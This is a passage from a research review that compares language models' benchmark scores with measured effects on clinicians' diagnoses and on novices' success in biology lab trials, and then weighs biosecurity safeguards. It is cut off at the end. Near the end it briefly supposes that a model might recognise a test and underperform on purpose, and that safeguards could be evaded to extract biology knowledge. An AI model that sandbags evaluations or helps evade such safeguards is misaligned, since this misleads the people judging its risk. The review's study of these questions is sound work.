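*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* is the most direct trial with a language model. It randomly assigned 44 physicians in Pakistan to receive either ordinary GPT-4o advice on six written cases or similar advice with deliberate errors in three of them. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, like the doctors in the earlier Pakistan trial. They could use ordinary resources instead of the advice, and about 70% consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician.

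Physicians who received the flawed advice scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. The adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points (8.3 to 19.7). These scores cover all six cases. If the errors lowered scores only on the cases that contained them, the loss on those cases was about 28 points. The trial is strong evidence that training doesn't make physicians immune to flawed advice. It had no group without a model, so it can't show whether the flawed advice was worse than no advice.

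*AI Consilium* (2026) cites another randomized experiment, by Jabbour and colleagues, in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate. Visual explanations of the AI's reasoning did not eliminate the effect. Clinicians may therefore miss a mistake even when the tool shows how it reached its answer.

In their simulated consultations, Cusacovich and colleagues also checked how often the doctor's first diagnosis matched a wrong suggestion from the assistant. The two matched in 55.8% of these consultations when the doctor could see the suggestion and in 38.8% when the assistant ran hidden in the background. The difference could be due to chance (odds ratio 2.08, 0.89 to 5.19). A comparison group matters here because doctors often made the same mistake without seeing the suggestion.

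#### Experience and rare errors

Experience with a task gives some protection against wrong suggestions from an AI system. *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly and very experienced ones 82.3%. When it was wrong, the figures fell to 19.8% and 45.5%. The researchers had made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. A real product might be wrong much less often, so these percentages don't predict its total harm.

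*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomized crossover trial that found much less harm. Pathologists adopted wrong advice and lost accuracy in 12 of 5,264 assisted readings, or 0.2%. The model was wrong in only 120 of those readings, so it misled pathologists in a tenth of the cases where it could have. The 0.2% is low both because the model was rarely wrong and because the pathologists usually resisted its wrong advice.

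In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), another pathology experiment, experts changed their answer from one side of a 25% threshold to the other to agree with the AI in 67 of 560 assessments. They corrected a mistake in 29 of these and abandoned a right answer in the other 38, which is about 7% of the 560. Time pressure didn't change how often this happened, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

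*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial with real patients, reports that physicians' notes from visits with and without the chatbot were almost impossible to tell apart. The physicians therefore probably didn't copy its assessments wholesale. But the notes could look just as similar if the physicians ignored the chatbot, so the result isn't good evidence that they would resist bad advice they had read.

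#### Adding harm to the example

Patients who are already getting good care usually far outnumber those with a correctable mistake, so even rare bad advice can matter. Suppose the tool gives seriously wrong advice about 10 of the 1,000 patients, and that all 10 were being treated correctly. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, physicians who had the right answer gave it up in about 35% of the cases where CORA was wrong. If clinicians do the same here, and a fifth of the affected patients then fare badly, the tool causes 0.7 failures and its net benefit falls from 1.7 to 1.0.

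Accuracy matters more once the example includes harm. If the better model gives seriously wrong advice about only one patient in 1,000, and is right 99% of the time when a correction is needed, the net benefit rises by 0.8. If the clinic instead raises uptake from 0.5 to 0.8, and clinicians follow wrong advice proportionally more often too, the net benefit rises by only 0.6. So uptake doesn't always matter more than accuracy. A clinic needs to know how often the model gives dangerous advice about its own patients, and a score of 97% on exam questions doesn't measure that.

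### When clinicians ignore good advice

The opposite mistake, rejecting correct advice, reduces uptake. In an experiment published in 2023, Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues gave professional radiologists chest X-rays and varied whether they also saw an AI system's predictions and the patient's clinical history. The history improved their diagnoses, but the predictions did not consistently do so.

Agarwal and colleagues compared radiologists' judgements with those of an ideal reader who gives each piece of evidence its proper weight. The radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight compared with their own reading. They also treated the two as independent, although both were based on the same image. If a faint shadow misleads the radiologist, it may also mislead the AI, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if their readings were independent. The researchers concluded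 that, unless these errors in weighing evidence could be corrected, it was usually better to assign a case to either the radiologist or the AI alone than to have the radiologist use the AI's prediction.

The experiment tested an earlier generation of AI, which produced probabilities for findings on an image and could not discuss them. It shows that an accurate prediction can fail to help an expert, but it can't be used to estimate how often today's clinicians will ignore a language model.

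When CORA was right and physicians had started out wrong, they adopted its answer 64.3% of the time. The rate was 76.9% when they thought at least one of its citations supported the answer, and 34.0% when they didn't. But when CORA was wrong and physicians had started out right, apparent support went with worse decisions. Physicians kept their right answer in 23 of 25 cases when they thought no citation supported CORA's answer, and in only 8 of 23 cases when they thought at least one did.

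Citations therefore seem to increase reliance on both good and bad answers. This evidence is weaker than a randomized comparison because Chanda and colleagues didn't vary the citations, and a physician may judge a citation supportive because the answer already seems plausible. The overall result was still favourable, since physicians changed 110 answers from wrong to right and 23 from right to wrong.

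### What clinicians and patients already have

The first factor in the chain, the number of correctable mistakes, depends on the help clinicians already have. If textbooks and colleagues already catch 3 of the example's 8 correctable mistakes, the tool can correct only the other 5, and it prevents 1.1 failures instead of 1.7. The Spanish simulation, like the French kidney trial, therefore probably overstates the gain over a doctor's usual resources.

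This feature also differs between health systems. Agweyu and colleagues suggest that Penda Health's regular audits, peer review and feedback may have left AI Consult less to improve than in a clinic without them. That is plausible, but the trial didn't vary these features. To measure their influence, researchers would have to randomize both the language model and the other resources, for instance by giving some clinicians a reference work, some a model, some both and some neither.

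The effect of a better decision on the outcome depends on whether the patient can get the recommended care. Clinicians told Obong'o and colleagues that AI Consult sometimes recommended drugs unavailable in Kenya or tests that clinics like theirs don't usually perform. Such an answer would be correct on an exam if it matched the textbook, even though the clinician can't carry it out. Impractical advice could also lead clinicians to ignore the tool, including its better suggestions.

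Clinicians' ratings of a tool are a poor way to detect these problems. Clinicians rated 31% of AI Consult's replies and gave 99.5% of those a thumbs up, but physicians who reviewed advice from the same version found something potentially harmful in 7.8% of visits. The ratings cover only the replies that clinicians chose to rate and, like the UCLA physicians' reports on their scribes, miss any error that the clinicians didn't notice.

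### Checks before deployment

Raman and colleagues propose that every publisher of a medical benchmark also publish a BenchmarkCard, a form that lists the designer's assumptions about real use. The designer states who wrote the cases, whether they contain all the necessary information, whether the model has one turn or several, whether its answer counts as the final decision, and which outcome the score measures. A hospital then compares each entry with how it plans to use the model. A benchmark of complete cases written by experts would differ in several of these ways from the work of a tool that comments on clinicians' notes.

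The card shows where a benchmark and a workflow differ but not how much each difference matters. Raman and colleagues therefore add a procedure they call staged evaluation:

1. Compare the BenchmarkCard with the planned use.
2. Collect a sample of real conversations or records to test the assumptions about the task.
3. Measure how far performance falls on this sample, and improve the model where the fall is large.
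4. Rank the assumptions about users' decisions and patients' outcomes by importance and by how much is already known about them.
5. Test the most important ones with studies of users' behaviour or randomized trials.

In response to concerns about cost, Raman and colleagues argue that a few samples are enough to test the assumptions about the task, and that researchers can sometimes rely on earlier studies for the rest. That is reasonable for the first three steps, but a trial of patient outcomes can be enormous, as the example shows. They also suggest changing the workflow to make an assumption true, for instance by adding reminders to follow the model's recommendations. Such reminders could increase uptake, but they would also encourage clinicians to follow wrong advice.

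Another objection is that benchmarks have driven much of the progress in machine learning, so medicine shouldn't need anything different. Raman and colleagues answer that in programming, for example, a test can closely resemble real use, whereas a medical benchmark can't contain the behaviour of future patients and clinicians. This difference is smaller for work such as assigning billing codes, where a hospital can check the answers directly. Raman and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet shown that BenchmarkCards improve deployment decisions.

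*Toward Workflow-Aware Benchmarking for Healthcare NLP Agents* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stage of testing between exam questions and studies in clinics. A model would work through short simulated episodes in which new information arrives partway through, such as a late test result or a new warning sign in a patient's message. The score would reflect whether the model updates its account of the facts, supports its claims with sources and passes the case to a person when it should. Before testing, clinicians would decide how much worse a missed emergency is than an unnecessary referral. Yao and colleagues have not yet run the test, and they say that even a good result would not show that patients benefit.

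To measure the effect on decisions, Barone and colleagues recommend recording the clinician's first judgement, the model's advice and the final plan. Where possible, clinicians in the control arm should get a chance to reconsider, so that the benefit of a second look doesn't count as a benefit of the model. Researchers should decide in advance how much extra harm would be unacceptable, because a small study that finds no significant increase in harm hasn't shown that a tool is safe.

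*Position: Benchmarks Do Not Measure Deployment Readiness in Clinical AI* argues that benchmarks should be used only to find candidate models, never to justify deployment. It says that many health AI systems with high accuracy on past data have failed in practice, while others with modest scores have helped patients. Its recommendation seems right for tools that influence treatment. A benchmark is an easy way to rule out a model that doesn't know enough, but it doesn't measure most of the steps between a model's output and the patient's outcome.

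### When trials lag behind the models

The best reply to this argument is that trials take too long. The Kenyan trial used a version of GPT-4o from May 2025, and its results appeared in June 2026. Agweyu and colleagues call the results "a temporal benchmark rather than a fixed estimate of capability". A hospital that insists on a trial of the exact model it plans to use may never adopt a current one, and patients could miss a benefit while it waits.

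This is a serious problem, but it affects some factors more than others. Results about accuracy go out of date quickly, but a new model doesn't change which drugs a clinic stocks, how many alerts its clinicians already receive or what its patients can afford. In the example without harm, even perfect advice would avert only 1.9 failures per 1,000 if everything else stayed the same.

A hospital can therefore combine results from older trials with quick tests of the new model. It can run the model on live records without showing anyone the advice, as Vanderbilt did with its suicide-risk model before the trial. Within weeks, the hospital would know how often the model gives advice and, after physicians have reviewed a sample, how often that advice is right or dangerous. The hospital could then give the tool to a randomly chosen group of clinicians first and measure what they do with its advice.

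Evidence about uptake can go out of date too. A newer model may ask for missing facts, raise fewer pointless alerts or explain its advice more persuasively. Each of these changes could lead clinicians to accept more good advice, but more persuasive explanations could also lead them to accept more bad advice. The hospital should therefore measure how often clinicians accept good and bad advice again when it changes the model.

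## Testing whether biology knowledge scores predict help in the laboratory

Researchers and governments also need to know whether language models' scores on biology tests predict how much the models help people in the laboratory. Models now beat experts on difficult questions about viruses, so they might enable untrained people to do dangerous laboratory work. When a model makes people more successful at a task that could cause harm, researchers call the improvement uplift. They can measure uplift in the same way they measure a model's effect on doctors.

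Doctors have years of practical training to draw on when they use a model's advice, while a novice in a wet lab (a laboratory where people handle physical biological materials) has almost none. A model can describe a technique, but part of the skill is tacit knowledge, such as judging by eye whether cells look healthy, which people usually pick up by watching and practising.

### How o3 outscored virologists

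Much of the concern comes from the Virology Capabilities Test, a knowledge benchmark that Jasper Götting and colleagues published in April 2025. Its questions cover practical problems in virus research. OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of virologists on questions from their own specialties, according to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

The virologists also scored low on the test, averaging 22% according to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026). They had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could consult anything except language models and colleagues. Strict marking keeps the scores low, because each question lists several statements and an answer counts only if it picks out every true one and no false one. Someone who judges each statement correctly 75% of the time would get about 24% of five-statement questions right (0.75⁵).

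These questions are closer to laboratory work than MedQA is to clinical work, because they ask for help a researcher might want from a colleague. But experts wrote them in technical language and included the relevant details. A novice whose experiment failed may not know which details to include, just as the volunteers in the Oxford study left out important symptoms.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

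In the summer of 2025, the research nonprofit Active Site ran the largest trial so far of whether models help novices in a wet lab (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). The researchers recruited 153 adults around Boston, most of them undergraduates and half from biology-related fields. They excluded anyone with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques.

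All 153 participants had four hours of training in how to use language models before the researchers randomly assigned them to two arms. The 76 people in the control arm had ordinary internet access, including YouTube, online textbooks and discussion forums that they could read but not post in. The researchers blocked AI tools in this arm, including the AI summaries in search results. The other 77 people had the same resources plus the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, without the usual safety filters.

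Participants came to the laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They worked alone on five tasks, three of which formed a core sequence that stood in for building a virus from its genetic code. All the materials were low-risk. The instructions gave only the goal of each task, so participants had to find a method, choose materials from a stock list and learn to use the equipment. They could try as often as they liked. Staff checked samples against a fixed standard without knowing which group they came from.

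| Task | Success with models | Success with internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring out small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring an amount of RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Four people with models and five without them succeeded at all three core tasks, which was the main outcome. The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

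Models may have helped people grow cells. Those with models succeeded about six days sooner on average, but the 14-point difference in success rates could be due to chance. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the difference was statistically significant (80% succeeded with models and 63% without). That result is weaker than it looks because leaving out people who dropped out partly undoes the randomization, and because the researchers used a one-sided test, which can detect only a benefit and so reaches significance more easily.

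#### What the trial could detect

Hong and colleagues planned the trial expecting 18.8% of the control arm and 40.4% of the model group to complete the core sequence, but far fewer did. At the success rate they saw in the control arm, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

Before the results were known, biology experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) forecast success rates of 27% with models and 12% without. The forecast gain of 15 percentage points lies outside the trial's rough 95% interval for the difference, which runs from −9 to 6 points. However, the forecast ratio of 2.25 lies inside the trial's interval for the ratio. The trial is therefore good evidence that mid-2025 models didn't enable an extra 15 in every 100 novices to finish the sequence, but poor evidence about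 whether they doubled a very small chance of finishing it.

The researchers fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together. It accounted for differences in participants' skill and treated the effects on different tasks as related, so that each task's result gave some information about the others. For a typical task of this kind, the researchers estimated that language models multiply the success rate by 1.4. The 95% credible interval, which contains the true value with 95% probability if the statistical model's assumptions hold, runs from 0.74 to 2.62. The same analysis gave a ratio of 1.3 for the core sequence, although slightly fewer participants with language models than without had completed it. As Active Site points out, one or two lucky participants could have reversed that count.

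The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people succeeded, and the interval still includes no effect. But 1.4 is probably a better estimate than 0.79, because it doesn't depend on just nine people.

Partial progress also favored the model group. The researchers split four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them, all but the last step of assembling DNA. This is weaker evidence than the count suggests, because anyone who completes a late step has also completed the earlier ones, so a small lead at the start of a task can carry through the rest of it. A separate analysis that accounted for how far each person got put the probability that models helped at between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

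#### What participants found useful

People in the model group sent an average of 23 prompts a day. Yet both groups most often named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Votes for models were split between several products, so YouTube's lead over them is hard to interpret. Still, a video can show how to hold a tool or what healthy cells look like, which is hard to convey in text.

The model group's opinion of the models fell between the second and eighth weeks, while the control group became more convinced that a model would have helped. The two groups reported similar effort and frustration, so the model group seems to have been disappointed with the models rather than with the work in general.

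People who used the models more were not clearly more successful at growing cells. The odds ratio was 1.39, with an interval from 0.71 to 2.73, so this is only weak evidence that use made no difference. People who are struggling may also ask more questions, which would hide a benefit. About 40% of the model group never uploaded an image, although a photograph can be the easiest way to show a problem.

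#### Where the models misled them

The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells. They were much worse at helping with DNA assembly, where participants had to choose the right pieces from a collection before starting the practical work. Participants with models first requested materials sooner than the control group, but were about as likely to request the correct ones.

According to the trial's records, 56 of the 60 people in the model group who requested materials asked for the right ones. Only 12 went on to assemble the DNA correctly, which at first suggested that poor manual technique was the main obstacle.

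Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) give a different explanation in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*. They work with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and did the analysis with researchers from RAND, a US research institute. They found that many of the 56 had requested several pieces, only some of which were right. According to the participants' notebooks, 27 used a wrong combination in their last attempt, and another 4 used the right pieces with the wrong method. Only 29 of the 60 were following a plan that could have worked.

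| Model group, assembling DNA | People |
|---|---|
| Requested materials | 60 |
| Used the right pieces in their last attempt | 33 |
| Also used a suitable method | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

Of the people with a workable plan, 41% succeeded, compared with 21% of the 56 in the original count. Choosing the pieces needs no manual skill, and in the transcripts the models often gave wrong advice about it. So at least part of the failure came from the kind of problem a knowledge benchmark is supposed to test.

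If all 60 people had had a workable plan and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 of the 77 (32%) would have completed the task, compared with 18% in the control arm. This estimate is probably too high, because the people who found a workable plan may also have been better at laboratory work. Rodriguez and colleagues partly acknowledge this when they say that the others might have failed anyway. But the estimate suggests that better advice alone could have made the models clearly useful for this task.

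### Novices at a computer

Zhang and colleagues found much greater uplift when novices answered questions instead of doing experiments. Ten people without a scientific background worked through six sets of biology questions over two months, alternating between tasks with models and tasks with only the internet. Another 47 people, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, worked on longer design and coding problems. Most did only one task, with or without models. Participants had up to 13 hours for the most complex tasks.

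Overall, novices with models had an accuracy of just over 17%, roughly 3.4 times the controls' accuracy of about 5%. The paper describes them as 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio.

On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% with the internet and 27.7% with models. On a similar test about human pathogens, they scored 10.4% and 41.3%. Experts without models averaged 22.2% and 31.0% on these tests, less than the novices with models. On a test of molecular biology, the experts scored higher than the novices with models, 32.5% against 25.3%.

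Models alone often did better still, scoring 49.2% on the molecular biology test, nearly twice the score of the novices who used them. On LAB-Bench, a set of questions about biology research, models alone scored 60.5%, compared with 42.2% for novices using models. Like the doctors who used GPT-4, the novices used only part of what the models could do. Most participants tried to check the models' answers, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. Zhang and colleagues found that people who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. Deferring makes sense when the model is far more accurate than its user, but the user would then also accept the model's mistakes.

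The one clear exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of hard questions from many fields, on which novices with models scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that people add something on open-ended problems. However, the researchers stopped collecting data on this exam early because a few participants had found its questions in full on the internet. The novices' higher score may partly reflect answers that people looked up.

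Participants were also overconfident. When they said they were 100% sure, they were right about 45% of the time with models and 35% without them. Overconfidence does more harm in a laboratory than in a quiz, because following a wrong plan can waste a week.

### Why the two studies differ

The effect was larger at the computer than in the laboratory, and the two kinds of task must differ in how much a model can help with them. Better models can't explain the gap, because both studies gave participants o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, along with some others. Chance doesn't seem to be enough to explain it either, since the 3.4-fold rise in accuracy is above 2.62, the top of the laboratory trial's pooled interval.

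An important difference is that a novice in a laboratory still has to carry out the model's instructions. In the computer-based study, a correct answer copied into the form earns full marks, and 80.5% of those with models reported getting direct answers to key questions. That study therefore measures something fairly close to the performance of the model alone.

The novices at the computer also started with a complete question written by an expert, which they could give to a model. Participants in the laboratory had to notice when something had gone wrong and describe it. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not know which follow-up questions to ask or recognise when an answer is wrong.

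The control groups also differed greatly in how much they could do without a model. The internet was of little use on the Virology Capabilities Test, where people without models scored 5.1%. In the laboratory, 55% of the control arm learned to grow cells without a teacher or a model, probably in large part from videos, which left less for a model to add.

One part of the computer-based study supports this explanation. On a long virus-related design problem, the researchers gave everyone the key scientific paper, and the benefit of having models disappeared (53.4% with them, 58.2% without). Zhang and colleagues think the paper turned a search problem into a reading exercise. The result is shaky because the participants' instructions accidentally left out a required section and the models sometimes refused to help. But it matches the pattern in the trials with doctors, where large effects appeared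 only when the control group scored poorly.

The ratio also exaggerates the contrast, because strict marking turns a moderate improvement in knowledge into a large improvement in score. If every question had five statements and a person judged each independently, a score of 5.1% would mean judging 55% of statements correctly, barely better than chance, and a score of 27.7% would mean judging 77% correctly. Accuracy on single statements would have risen by a factor of 1.4, while the test score rose by a factor of 5.4.

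The overall gain at the computer was about 12 percentage points, slightly less than the 14-point difference in growing cells. The average difference across the five laboratory tasks was about 5 points. So uplift was probably smaller in the laboratory, but the gap is much narrower than it seems when comparing "4.16 times" with "no significant difference".

Finally, the participants may have differed in how well they used the models. Some participants in the computer-based study had experience evaluating language models or writing prompts for them, while most of the laboratory participants were students with four hours of training. It's hard to say how much each of these differences matters, because neither study gave the same people both kinds of task.

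Professional scientists seem to have a similar experience. According to Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT found that researchers use AI a great deal but get less help from it in the laboratory. Lack of skill can't be the whole reason in their case. Physical experiments also take time, however good the advice is.

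### The Los Alamos pilot

A smaller trial came before the one in Boston. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) recruited ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States who had never worked in a wet lab. They randomly assigned five to use OpenAI's o1 and the internet, and five to use only the internet. Over three days, the participants tried to get bacteria to make a harmless protein, and the researchers checked for the protein with a laboratory instrument.

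Three of the five people with o1 succeeded on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. If o1 made no difference and four of the ten people succeeded, the o1 group would have a lead at least this large about a quarter of the time. After a second attempt, four people with o1 had succeeded. The paper reports three successes for the control group, but its results for the separate attempts add up to two.

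Staff also helped anyone who got stuck, for instance with writing another prompt, so that everyone could complete as much of the task as possible. This was reasonable in a pilot whose purpose was to learn how to run such a study, but the success rates therefore don't measure what novices could do without staff help.

The observations are more useful than the counts. An earlier version of ChatGPT that could see and speak kept telling volunteers to press a red button that their equipment didn't have. The problem seemed to go away with o1, but people complained that reading its long answers slowed the work down. Scoring that rewards long answers, as in the management trial, would miss this slowdown.

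Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend that later studies use tasks that hardly anyone can complete without a model, because a model cannot provide uplift on a task that everyone can already do. They also argue that these studies should aim to describe in detail how people succeed or fail, since people vary too much for statistical tests to be of much use.

The second recommendation makes sense for ten people, and the reanalysis of the Active Site transcripts shows how much can be learned from studying individual attempts closely. The first is riskier. The core sequence in Boston was such a task, and the trial had only nine successes in total, too few to learn much about it. If about half of the control arm can complete a task, such as growing cells, there is room for improvement and a trial is much more likely to detect it. Splitting tasks into steps, which Romero-Severson and colleagues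 also recommend, reduces the problem because people who fail at the end still provide information.

### Trials with trained biologists

A model's knowledge might help trained biologists more than novices, because biologists already have the hands-on skills that novices lack. AI developers have tested this only on written tasks. In 2024 OpenAI asked 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students with some biology training to answer questions about creating a biological threat, with or without GPT-4. On a 10-point scale, GPT-4 raised accuracy by 0.88 points among the biologists and 0.25 among the students. Neither gain was statistically significant. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, describes the result as a mild uplift at most. It also cites a RAND exercise in which access to a language model did not significantly change how viable people's attack plans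 were.

Later models seem to have helped more. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5, which describes its tests of the model, reports that biologists with the model scored 1.97 times as high on a virus reconstruction task as those with only the internet. In trials described in its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, biologists earned 64% of the available points with models and 37% without them, a statistically significant difference, though even the best plans were not fully workable.

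That last finding shows the limits of scoring a written plan. A marking scheme gives points for each correct element, so a plan with nine good steps and one fatal error can score 90% even though it would produce nothing in a laboratory. The scores in the management trial with doctors had a related weakness.

The OpenAI result fits the idea that people with more training benefit more from a model, because they can ask better questions and spot mistakes. But the difference between biologists and students could easily be due to chance, and the Anthropic trials used other tasks and much newer models. None of the biologists had to carry out their plans. METR says trials with experts are harder to run, partly because experts are harder to recruit and partly because success is harder to define for a new design than for an established method. It argues that researchers should start piloting such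 trials now.

### Evidence on newer models

The models in the Boston trial are now more than a year old. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled its participants, and that they respond much better to badly written prompts. The researchers expect that a new trial could find greater uplift. This is plausible, especially for assembling DNA, where wrong advice was clearly part of the problem. But their finding is only about the models' advice. Even with a better model, a novice still has to describe the problem and follow the instructions, and better advice may help less with tasks where people mainly needed to see the technique.

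In September 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 could give meaningful help to someone with a basic technical background who wanted to make a known biological or chemical weapon. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the model can't yet replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. The company holds this view with some uncertainty, and it is a judgement rather than the result of a trial like Active Site's.

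Benchmarks are also becoming more like ordinary laboratory work. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, introduces 100 routine tasks in which AI agents interpret raw experimental data. OpenAI argues that older benchmarks, which use charts and images selected for scientific papers, may miss the ambiguity of everyday results. The new tasks should better test whether a model can make sense of a failed experiment. But the agents work on data already collected by someone else, so the benchmark still measures the model alone.

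Few groups could repeat the laboratory trial quickly. It cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, according to METR, and developers released four new leading models while it was running. In September 2026, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* still cited it as the evidence on how much models help novices in the laboratory.

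## Deciding what a knowledge test shows about dangerous uplift

A developer about to release a model usually has its scores on biology tests but no laboratory trial of it, and still has to decide how strictly to limit what the model will do in biology. How much the scores should count depends on how often models that give uplift pass such tests and how often models that don't give uplift pass them too.

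### Ruling uplift out and ruling it in

Imagine 100 new models, 20 of which give material uplift, meaning enough help to make a dangerous project clearly more likely to succeed. All 100 take a knowledge test. In this invented example, 95% of the models that give uplift pass, and so do 70% of the rest:

| | Pass | Fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models that give uplift | 19 | 1 | 20 |
| Models that don't | 56 | 24 | 80 |
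| All models | 75 | 25 | 100 |

Before the test, each of these models has a 20% probability of giving uplift. A pass raises it to 25% (19 ÷ 75) and a fail lowers it to 4% (1 ÷ 25), so the test is much better at ruling uplift out than ruling it in. Doctors use a sensitive blood test for clots the same way. A negative result makes a clot very unlikely, while a positive one is mainly a reason to order a scan.

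A low score on a real knowledge test probably tells us more about dangerous uplift than a high score does. A model that knows little virology can hardly help anyone with it, but a model that knows a lot may still be no help to someone who asks the wrong questions or can't handle the equipment. Medical exam scores were also more useful for rejecting models than for choosing them.

A test can rule out uplift only if some models fail it. A researcher who worked on the Boston laboratory trial, writing for METR, points out that developers used to rely on biology benchmarks because models did worse than experts, and that models now beat experts on most of them. Suppose 20 of 100 models give uplift. If all 20 pass, and 78 of the other 80 do too, a pass raises the probability that a model gives uplift only from 20% to 20.4%. A higher pass mark could make the test useful again, but setting it requires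 knowing how much knowledge makes a difference in the laboratory, which the scores alone don't show.

A failing score can also be misleading. In the triage studies, the same models handled the same emergency very differently depending on whether they had to reply with a letter. Safety training can also lower scores, because a model that refuses to answer scores poorly but keeps its knowledge, which someone might later extract by evading the safeguards. Anthropic therefore took several of its biology scores for Claude Mythos 5.1 from an earlier version without this training. Even that version refused or did worse than it could on a small fraction of tasks, though Anthropic believes this didn't affect its conclusions.

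A model might also recognise the test and underperform on purpose. If this meant that 14 uplift-giving models passed instead of 19, their pass rate would be 70%, the same as that of the other models. Neither a pass nor a fail would then change the 20% probability of uplift.

### Where the medical comparison holds and where it breaks down

In both medicine and the laboratory, a person has to ask the model for help, judge its reply and act on it, and can make mistakes at each step, as users did in the Oxford and Boston studies. The medical evidence is therefore a good reason to expect that a model's score on a biology test overstates how much the model will help a novice.

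The clinical evidence is a weaker reason to expect a small gain among novices, because they have far more room to improve. The US doctors in the first GPT-4 trial scored 74% without the model, so no model could have added more than 26 points. In the Boston trial, 93% of the novices in the control arm failed the core laboratory sequence. A model that made up for their lack of practical skill could have a much larger effect than any seen in US doctors.

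Medicine is also mostly concerned with the average patient, whereas a single successful misuse of a model can cause a catastrophe. Suppose 100 people independently attempt something dangerous, and each has a 0.1% chance of succeeding without a model and a 0.2% chance with one. Almost everyone fails either way, but the chance that at least one person succeeds rises from 10% to 18%. By the sample-size formula used for the clinic example, a trial would need about 23,500 people per arm to detect this doubling, compared with about 77 in the Boston trial.

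A determined person can also try again. Suppose each attempt has a 5% chance of success without a model and a 10% chance with one. After ten independent attempts, the chances of at least one success are 40% and 65%. The ratio falls from 2 to 1.6, but the difference grows from 5 percentage points to 25. Real attempts aren't independent, because someone with a wrong plan may keep repeating it. Participants in Boston could try again only within the trial's eight weeks, and Hong and colleagues didn't allow them to study the tasks at home.

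Trials go out of date in both fields. A hospital that relies on an old trial may miss out on a useful tool, but a developer that does so may release a model that is more dangerous than the trial suggested.

The comparison is weakest for agents, AI systems that carry out a series of steps on their own. An agent can look up a method, draft a plan, check it and correct it without waiting for a person to ask the right follow-up question, so it could have prevented some of the failures in Boston that came from bad plans. Someone would still have to handle the cells, unless an automated laboratory did it. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to models connected to such tools. For any steps the agent takes over, how well the model performs alone is a much better guide to what will happen, provided it is tested on doing the whole task rather than answering questions about it.

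### The case for precaution

Some people argue that high scores justify safeguards until researchers have ruled uplift out. The strength of this argument depends on the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let C be the cost of safeguards to legitimate users, H the harm that the safeguards would prevent if the model gives uplift, and p the probability that it does. Safeguards are worth having when

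p × H > C, or H ÷ C > 1 ÷ p.

In the invented example, p is 0.25 after a pass, so safeguards are worthwhile if the harm is more than 4 times their cost. After a fail, p is 0.04, so the harm must be more than 25 times the cost. The test therefore changes the decision only when the ratio of harm to cost is between 4 and 25. If the harm is 1,000 times the cost, as it might be for an epidemic, even a model that fails should have safeguards.

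METR's author adds a practical reason to start early. The filters that block dangerous biology requests probably took teams of engineers months to build, so a developer that waits for a worrying trial result may not have them ready. Using the filters early also gives the developer time to find out which harmless requests they block.

The main objection is that precaution hinders science. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic cut that model's biology blocks by about 85% because too many were false positives, while still blocking work such as virology and toxicology. If most of the original blocks were unnecessary, C was larger than it needed to be. Precautions kept "until uplift is ruled out" could also last forever. The Boston trial's pooled estimate still allowed a 2.6-fold increase in success, and no affordable trial could exclude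 a small increase in a very rare success.

These are good arguments for narrower safeguards, but not for having none. A developer can restrict only the most dangerous topics and give vetted researchers more access. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the general public gets a version with strong biology safeguards, and organisations doing biomedical research can apply for the less restricted one. Developers can't do this with models whose weights anyone can download. They can't tighten those models' safeguards after release, so precaution before release matters more.

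### The case that scores overstate the danger

The Boston trial is the best evidence that knowledge scores exaggerate the danger, and its result surprised most of the people who had tried to predict it. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists before the results were known. Their median forecasts of the share of novices who would complete all three core tasks were:

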